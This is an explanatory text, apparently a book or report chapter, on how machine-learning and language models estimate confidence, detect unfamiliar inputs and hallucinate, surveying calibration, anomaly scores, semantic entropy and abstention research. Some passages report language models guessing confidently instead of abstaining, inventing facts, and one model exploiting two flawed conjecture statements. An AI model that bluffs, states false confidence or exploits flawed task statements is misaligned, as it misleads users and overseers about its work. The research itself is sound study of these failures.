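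Changing the reward is harder than the penalty rule suggests. In *KARL*, models that received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error began to abstain early in training, before they had found answers they could get right, and never recovered. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining worked better, reducing wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

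The incentive to guess is therefore a choice. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would also be much less useful than a language model, so developers have to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid wrong ones.

### What post-training does to calibration

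After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

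The likely reason is that the two stages reward different things. If a particular word comes next in 70% of similar passages, a model gets the lowest average loss in pretraining by giving that word a probability of 70%, so pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied had the same kind of loss, but their training examples were much more predictable than text. The classifiers could fit nearly all of them, so a probability of 100% gave the lowest loss.

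A reward for correct answers works differently, because a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time can earn more by giving that answer every time. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, and nothing in the reward favours keeping any doubt. They argue that the resulting certainty carries over to similar questions where the answer is wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way, its average confidence on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from about 88% to above 98%. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

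Training on people's preferences can have a similar effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the pretrained Mistral-7B and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a possible mechanism from earlier work, in which the reward models that stand in for human raters tend to score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct.

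Other results conflict with this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their pretrained versions. Better accuracy could explain part of the fall in calibration error, because a model that gets more answers right at the same confidence is less overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives this explanation for a slight fall in calibration error after reinforcement learning, which barely changed AUROC (0.806 before, 0.809 after). But better accuracy can't easily explain the Qwen3 models' higher AUROC. Post-training can damage calibration, but how much depends on the training objective, the model and the measure of confidence.

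Developers can often repair the damage too. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, which reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Developers can also change the training reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration.

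Using one reward for both correctness and calibration can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues avoided this by having the model write its confidence after its solution and rewarding the two parts separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that calibration is also harder when a model states nearly the same confidence every time, because reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. Teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

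### Missing feedback and identical copies

Kalai and colleagues contrast models with students, who also bluff in exams but later learn from experience when to admit uncertainty. A deployed model usually does not learn this way, because its parameters stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. The chief inspector's findings about the football match that Microsoft Copilot invented came months after the police report. Such findings improve a model only if someone passes them to the developer and the developer uses them in training.

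Ratings from users are a poor substitute, because a user who misses an error can't report it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that training on human feedback can also lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with a user's beliefs. Developers could collect more outcomes, for example by recording whether a later scan confirmed a diagnosis, but some outcomes arrive years later or never.

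Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If two people each miss one error in ten, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may miss the same one in ten. A bad habit that would be limited to one employee can therefore, in a model, affect every organisation that uses it.

Copies of a model don't always give the same wrong answer, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Comparing those answers would have revealed the problem. Comparing answers would have been less useful when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials and the correct answer is 1.

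Checking the answer with another company's model did not help with that letter-counting question, because Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar errors. Language models process text as tokens that often contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, avoided the problem by spelling out the word one letter at a time.

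## Can a model recognise an input unlike its training data?

A model can often recognise an input that is obviously unlike its training data, but it does so much less often when the difference is subtle. A classifier can assign high confidence to inputs far from its training data, so engineers compute a separate anomaly score that measures how much an input differs from that data. They flag the input if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

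### Four ways to compute an anomaly score

The simplest method, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, treats a low value of the classifier's highest softmax probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so the method still separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

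The energy score uses the raw scores themselves and so keeps their overall level, which softmax discards. A program raises $e$ to the power of each raw score $z_k$, adds the results, takes the logarithm and changes the sign:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Lower energy means a more familiar input. The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example with a classifier for cats, dogs and horses:

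| Picture | Raw scores (cat, dog, horse) | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat that looks a little like a dog | 9, 8, 0 | 73.1% | −9.31 |
| A lorry | 4, 0, 0 | 96.5% | −4.04 |

A rule that flags inputs whose highest probability is below 90% would flag the cat and accept the lorry, whereas a rule that flags energies above −6 would flag only the lorry. The cat's highest probability is low because two classes fit it well, not because it is unfamiliar.

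Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It gave a probability of 1.0 to a picture from that set and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but the energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score 33%. Energy did better in these tests, but training does not guarantee this advantage, because adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy without changing the usual training loss.

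A third method measures distance inside the network. Just before it computes the raw scores, a classifier represents the input as a long list of numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training examples in each class $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$. They then compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those centres. The anomaly score of a new input with features $f(x)$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest centre:

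$$D(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives a gap more weight in features that vary little across the training examples. If a feature typically varies by 2 units, independently of the others, a gap of 6 adds 9 to the score. If it typically varies by 6 units, the same gap adds only 1. In a test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 95% of familiar images accepted, this distance detected 54.5% of house-number images, compared with 32.5% for the highest softmax probability. Lee and colleagues raised the figure to 96.4% by combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each input before measuring it.

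The fourth method compares several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train five by default, on the same data but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. Where the training data leave the answer open, the networks may diverge. If $p_m$ is the set of probabilities from network $m$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out probabilities are, the disagreement among $M$ networks is

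$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two networks each assign a blurred picture a 50% probability of being a cat and a 50% probability of being a dog. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction, so the disagreement is 0. If instead one network is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

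Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, estimated the range of models consistent with the training data and used it to detect unfamiliar images. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse.

### How researchers test the scores

Researchers usually train a classifier on one set of images and then test whether the score separates new images of the same kind from images in another set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an easier option, which is to leave some classes out of training and use them as the unfamiliar inputs. Here AUROC measures how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones.

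The other common measure is FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A score that does no better than chance gives 95%, and a perfect one gives 0%. The name is confusing because the "positives" are the familiar inputs, so FPR95 measures missed anomalies. The share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged is fixed at 5%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the same name for the reverse measure, setting the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reporting the share of normal inputs flagged.

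Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector has an FPR95 of 60%. It misses 60 of the unfamiliar inputs and flags the other 40, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only about one in 13 flagged inputs is unfamiliar.

### Near and far inputs

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar inputs into near ones, which resemble the training data, and far ones, which do not. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on a model that links images with text. The datasets treated as familiar include ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

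| Familiar images | Near images | FPR95, near | Far images | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's categories | 60.9% | Textures | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | Handwritten digits | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | Handwritten digits | 0.00% |

The ImageNet gap partly reflects how the benchmark's designers grouped the images. They sorted the CIFAR comparisons by what the images show but the ImageNet ones by how hard they were to detect, as Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Far images also aren't always easier to detect. In results from *AOE* (2026), a detector using the highest softmax probability missed 48.2% of near images and 31.7% of far ones when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, but 54.8% of near images and 58.7% of far ones when CIFAR-100 was.

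The same pattern can appear in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its highest softmax probability distinguished tweets from the articles with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Li and colleagues explain why unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are hard to detect. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had learned to tell cats from trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

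A further problem with uncertainty scores is that a model can be unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be right. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, detection methods that used the models' raw scores or probabilities had an average FPR95 above 60%.

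Detection of unfamiliar images improves with model size, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do because it wouldn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a hard test set whose unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones.

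Adding an "other" class works only if its examples resemble the inputs the model later receives. In one test, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods are fundamentally flawed because they measure odd features or uncertain labels instead of whether an input comes from a different source. This explains the failures on inputs that resemble the training data well. But the results on handwritten digits show that an indirect measure can work almost perfectly when the difference is large, so the scores are still useful for detecting gross faults, such as a camera feed connected to the wrong system.

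### The likelihood paradox

A generative model might seem better suited than a classifier to recognising unfamiliar inputs, because it learns what the training data look like as a whole, while a classifier learns only what separates its classes. Some generative models can compute a likelihood for any image, and this likelihood should be low for an unfamiliar image.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour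 of the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap partly to the variances of the two sets of images. Later researchers found that models like Glow mainly learn relationships between neighbouring pixels (summarised in Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*). An unfamiliar image with the same local patterns as the training images can therefore have a high likelihood, whatever it depicts.

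Neither explanation accounts for why the models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues point out that likelihood here is a density, and that the probability of generating an image from some region is the density multiplied by the region's volume. In one dimension, a density of 100 over an interval 0.00001 wide gives a probability of only 0.1%. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a region of very high density and negligible volume. Kamkari and colleagues therefore combined likelihood with an estimate of how many ways an image can vary locally, and the resulting detector matched or beat the best results from the same kinds of model.

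A more accurate generative model would not necessarily be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a simple density model to ImageNet features and found that detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the model less accurate. They argue that a detector needs an estimate of how likely an image is under the alternatives as well as under the training data, and a model of the training data alone can't provide both.

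### What surprise means for a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it does this at each position in the text it reads as well as the text it writes. The surprise of a token is

$$-\log_2 p(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. Averaging the surprise over a passage gives an anomaly score based on likelihood, with similar weaknesses. For example, a page that repeats one sentence a hundred times is strange, but it gets a low score because most of it is highly predictable.

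Surprise also measures how unusual the wording is, not whether a statement is false. A question about the year Canada won the men's football World Cup has a false premise, since Canada has never won it, but its ordinary wording may produce little surprise. A correct but rare surname may produce far more. Missing information is even harder to detect this way. If a problem asks how long a journey took and gives only the distance, it contains no unusual token to score, just as a pilot's omitted check leaves nothing visible for the other pilot to notice.

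A model can still object in its answer, by writing that Canada never won or that the speed is missing. Whether it does depends on its training, and a high surprise value does not by itself produce a warning. Rewarding only right answers probably discourages objections, because if every training problem has an answer, the model gets no practice in noticing when a problem has none.

Models also sometimes accept corrupted context, as when Wu's personal assistant read a stored error page as news.

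Li and colleagues tested anomaly scores on BART, a language model that predates current chatbots. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it reached 96.3% accuracy. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other collections, SNLI and QNLI. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, uncertainty-based scores also accepted over 95% of SNLI pairs and over 92% of QNLI pairs, so they were almost useless for telling the collections apart. But the task in SNLI is the same, with sentences from another source, so BART may have judged many of those pairs correctly, and accepting them may have been harmless.

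### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An anomaly score is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs, while a user mostly wants to know about wrong answers. The two overlap only in part, as this table shows for a classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | A photograph of a cat, labelled "dog" |
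| **Unfamiliar input** | A cartoon of a cat, labelled "cat" | A photograph of a lorry, labelled "cat" |

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the best ImageNet classifier they found correctly classified close to 91% of test images, which came from the same source as its training data. It therefore got about 9 in every 100 of these familiar images wrong. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images flags only 5 in 100, so it would miss at least 4 of the 9 errors even if every image it flagged were an error.

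A model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs depends on what is unfamiliar about them. If the input belongs to a category the model doesn't have, the model can't classify it correctly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing in front of a car whose vision system has no category for dogs. If only the conditions are new, such as fog or a different camera, the model still has the correct category and may choose it.

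Developers often want a model to work under new conditions instead of flagging them, and this can conflict with training it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new category, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar categories fell by more than 10%.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a safety monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, not by how many unfamiliar inputs it flags. They would still test it separately on each kind of unfamiliar input likely to occur, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may miss those caused by new objects.

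### Combining two signals in PAGER

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and their collaborators built *PAGER*, a system that tries to predict a model's error directly (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023). It applies to models that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated picture. The researchers observe that a model can have a large error despite low uncertainty, or can extrapolate correctly to inputs outside its training data. PAGER therefore combines an uncertainty score with a non-conformity score, which measures how well an input fits the relationship the model has learned.

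Both scores come from a training method called anchoring. The model receives a random training example $r$, the anchor, and the difference $x - r$ in place of the input $x$, and learns to give the same prediction for $x$ whichever anchor is used. For a new input, PAGER repeats the prediction with several anchors and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It then uses the new input as the anchor and predicts values for training examples whose true values are known. The largest error is the non-conformity score. A slower version instead measures how far the new input would have to move for those predictions to be correct.

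PAGER sorts a batch of inputs by each score, calling the lowest quarter low, the middle half moderate and the highest quarter high. It then assigns each input to one of four groups:

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like the training data | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested uncertainty and non-conformity separately and together on the rotated pictures. They counted a false negative when an input in one of the two safest groups had an error among the largest 20%, and a false positive when an input in one of the two riskiest groups had an error among the smallest 20%. Uncertainty alone gave 13.5% false negatives and 12.5% false positives, and non-conformity alone gave 13.2% and 13.1%. Together they gave 10.4% and 5.1%, so combining them mainly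 reduced false positives.

In tests on nine other datasets with gaps left in the training data, PAGER had fewer false negatives than DEUP on eight. DEUP trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. However, PAGER's groups are relative, so a quarter of every batch counts as highly uncertain even if the model handles the whole batch well. An operator would therefore need some checked answers to decide which groups are unsafe.

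LLNL reports that its scientists are beginning to use PAGER in large physics simulations, where a fast learned model replaces part of the calculation. If PAGER detects a likely failure, the simulation runs the original physics code for that time step. A false alarm wastes only computing time, but a missed error could carry over into every later step.

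## How reliable is the confidence that language models report?

PAGER applies to models that predict a number. Researchers have three main ways to get a confidence score from a language model. They can read the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, ask it how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. These scores usually rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would. Their absolute level is much less reliable, and is often too high on hard questions, where models make most of their errors.

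### Token probabilities

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often adjust for length. The calculation takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces these probabilities, but companies don't always release them.

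One weakness is that an answer's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning. A model may put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". The probability of each phrasing then understates the model's confidence in the answer.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to measure the calibration of token probabilities but found that written reasoning distorted them. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is very likely to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

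### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, and the answer takes only a few extra tokens. The percentage is itself generated text, so it need not match the model's token probabilities or its accuracy. It can also change with the wording of the request.

Models also tend to round the percentages they state. In Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. People round in the same way. Rounding matters most when someone wants to rank answers, because fifty answers all marked "95%" can't be ordered by confidence.

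### Agreement among repeated answers

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the answers by meaning before measuring the variation. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose.

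Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a railway station opened. Six answers mean 1887, in various wordings, three mean 1878 and one means 1901. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 bits |
| 1878 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 bits |
| 1901 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 bits |
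| **Total** | 10 | 1 | **1.295 bits** |

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of "1887" would also score 3.32 bits, and a model that gave the same year every time would look as uncertain as one that guessed a new year each time. This version only counts answers, so it works even when a company hides its model's probabilities. The standard version also uses those probabilities and performs about as well.

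Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. They also asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", which scored 0.698. The models were early ones such as LLaMA 2, and asking the model worked better with larger models, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller now.

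The method takes a lot of computation because it generates ten answers where a user wants one, then compares them. Longer texts take even more. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers had to split each one into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

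A more basic limit is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of 0. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times, it gave only two different counts, so the entropy was at most 1 bit. That is lower than in the railway example, where most of the answers could be right.

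### Does cautious wording reflect internal doubt?

Many users judge how sure a model is from its wording and never ask for a percentage. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of models' written reasoning with estimates of their internal confidence. They tested seven open models on mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Another language model scored how decisive each step sounded, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

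Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first used token probabilities. The second combined these with the network's internal activity and carried doubt forward from earlier steps. For the third, they had the model continue from the same point ten times and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. Across whole solutions, the correlation between decisive wording and confidence was 0.63 for token probabilities but only 0.10 for agreement among continuations. Whether a model's wording matches its confidence therefore depends heavily on the estimate used, and they suggest that models may have no single internal measure of uncertainty.

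Training a model to reason made its wording more cautious without making it less confident internally. On graduate-level questions, a small Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training because it wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, while its token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompts that asked reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference.

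Even if a model's wording matched its internal confidence perfectly, it could still mislead, because a model can be confident and wrong. Comparing the wording with accuracy is a more direct test, and a small DeepSeek model did badly on it. The model got 76% of legal questions right and 6% of very hard expert questions, but its reasoning sounded about equally decisive on both, with decisiveness scores of 0.67 and 0.68.

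### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

Michael and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 11 models, released in 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The results behind that average varied strongly with difficulty. To vary difficulty without changing the task, the researchers asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models then stated the probability that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. For a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, when the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

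People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, which makes confidence follow accuracy only loosely, so it doesn't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones. This is a problem for catching silent failures, because the score is most inflated where errors are most common.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. On the life-expectancy questions, their stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Their calibration error was also lower, at 0.037 compared with 0.150.

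The results for other tasks are less certain, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in the required format. This left 86 of the 230 law-school reasoning questions. They also discarded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", even though a user would want that kind of signal.

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested somewhat newer models. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a percentage confidence. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, on which guessing among the four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875.

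The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 82.7% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because both models' scores round to 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score at 0.367, compared with the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% confidence every time.

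The two best models also beat a human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. The margin is tiny, and a single volunteer can't show how people in general would do.

On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% confidence, which suggests that they could recognise when they had no basis for an answer. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident, which a user would probably prefer to overconfidence.

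### A model's forecasts for 100 open conjectures

Exam-style questions have known answers, and a model may have seen similar ones in training. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used unsolved mathematics instead. On 12 August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis and estimate its chance of proving or disproving each one. Only conjectures with an estimate of at least 50% qualified. The model then worked on them until 1 September.

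The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and two had flawed statements that the model had exploited. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked by computer. It had forecast an average chance of success of 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
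|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest forecasts. But the AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.52 to 0.91, which is probably too narrow because it treats the problems as unrelated, and one argument solved two linked problems while another solved three.

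The study's design also exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. The model chose problems because it had given them high estimates, which favours problems it had overestimated, and the study can't show how it would have forecast the ones it rejected. But this selection is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The researchers found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible way to simplify a problem as nearly a full proof.

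These forecasts were made before any work began, and a wrong forecast is not a silent failure. For the 75 conjectures that remained open, the system recorded partial progress and claimed no solution. It accepted a proof only after a separate copy of the model had checked it, so the checking may largely explain why it made no false claims about these conjectures.

### How often models guess

Another way to look for silent failures is to count how often a model answers when it should have abstained. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and reports the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The company calls this the "hallucination rate".

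Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that at its highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, still guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, and the rate fell without any loss of accuracy. So developers can reduce guessing without losing correct answers, even though most benchmarks reward guessing.

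The rate is not a measure of calibration, because it doesn't use confidence scores at all. Nor does it show how often a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out every question the model got right. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| No answer | 60 | 5 |
| Guessing rate | 25% | 50% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 50% | 5% |

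Model D guesses twice as often as Model C, but its answers are far more trustworthy. Its guessing rate would be 50% whether it stated 95% or 60% confidence in each answer, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated at 95% and badly underconfident at 60%.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The company therefore also publishes an index that adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model can't do well by declining to answer.

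Figures from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% later the same day, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to report better percentages. One common reward combines correctness with the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

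$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 70% of the time. It loses an average of 0.30 points if it states 100% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it states 70%. The model therefore scores highest by stating its real chance of being right. The separate point for a right answer is necessary because a model could otherwise avoid any penalty by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%.

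*CALIBER* extends this by having the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first statement is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, because the model can only judge the question at that point. The target for the second is whether that particular answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 75% for all eight, while the second is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones.

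The researchers trained two models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 new ones. When they trained the smaller model only to get answers right, its calibration error was 0.211 and its AUROC was 0.502, so its stated confidence was useless for finding errors. With *CALIBER*, the calibration error was 0.028 and the AUROC was 0.806, while accuracy was about one percentage point lower. These results are slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which stage of training to report.

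One method compared with *CALIBER* behaved much like Model A in the worked example with 100 answers. On the larger model, it gave nearly the same confidence every time. Its calibration error was 0.023, almost the same as *CALIBER*'s 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for *CALIBER*. Two other methods had slightly higher AUROCs than *CALIBER*.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model's calibration error was just 0.025. On SimpleQA, where it got only about 5% of the questions right, the error was 0.399, down from 0.887 before this training. The model was still far too confident on the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

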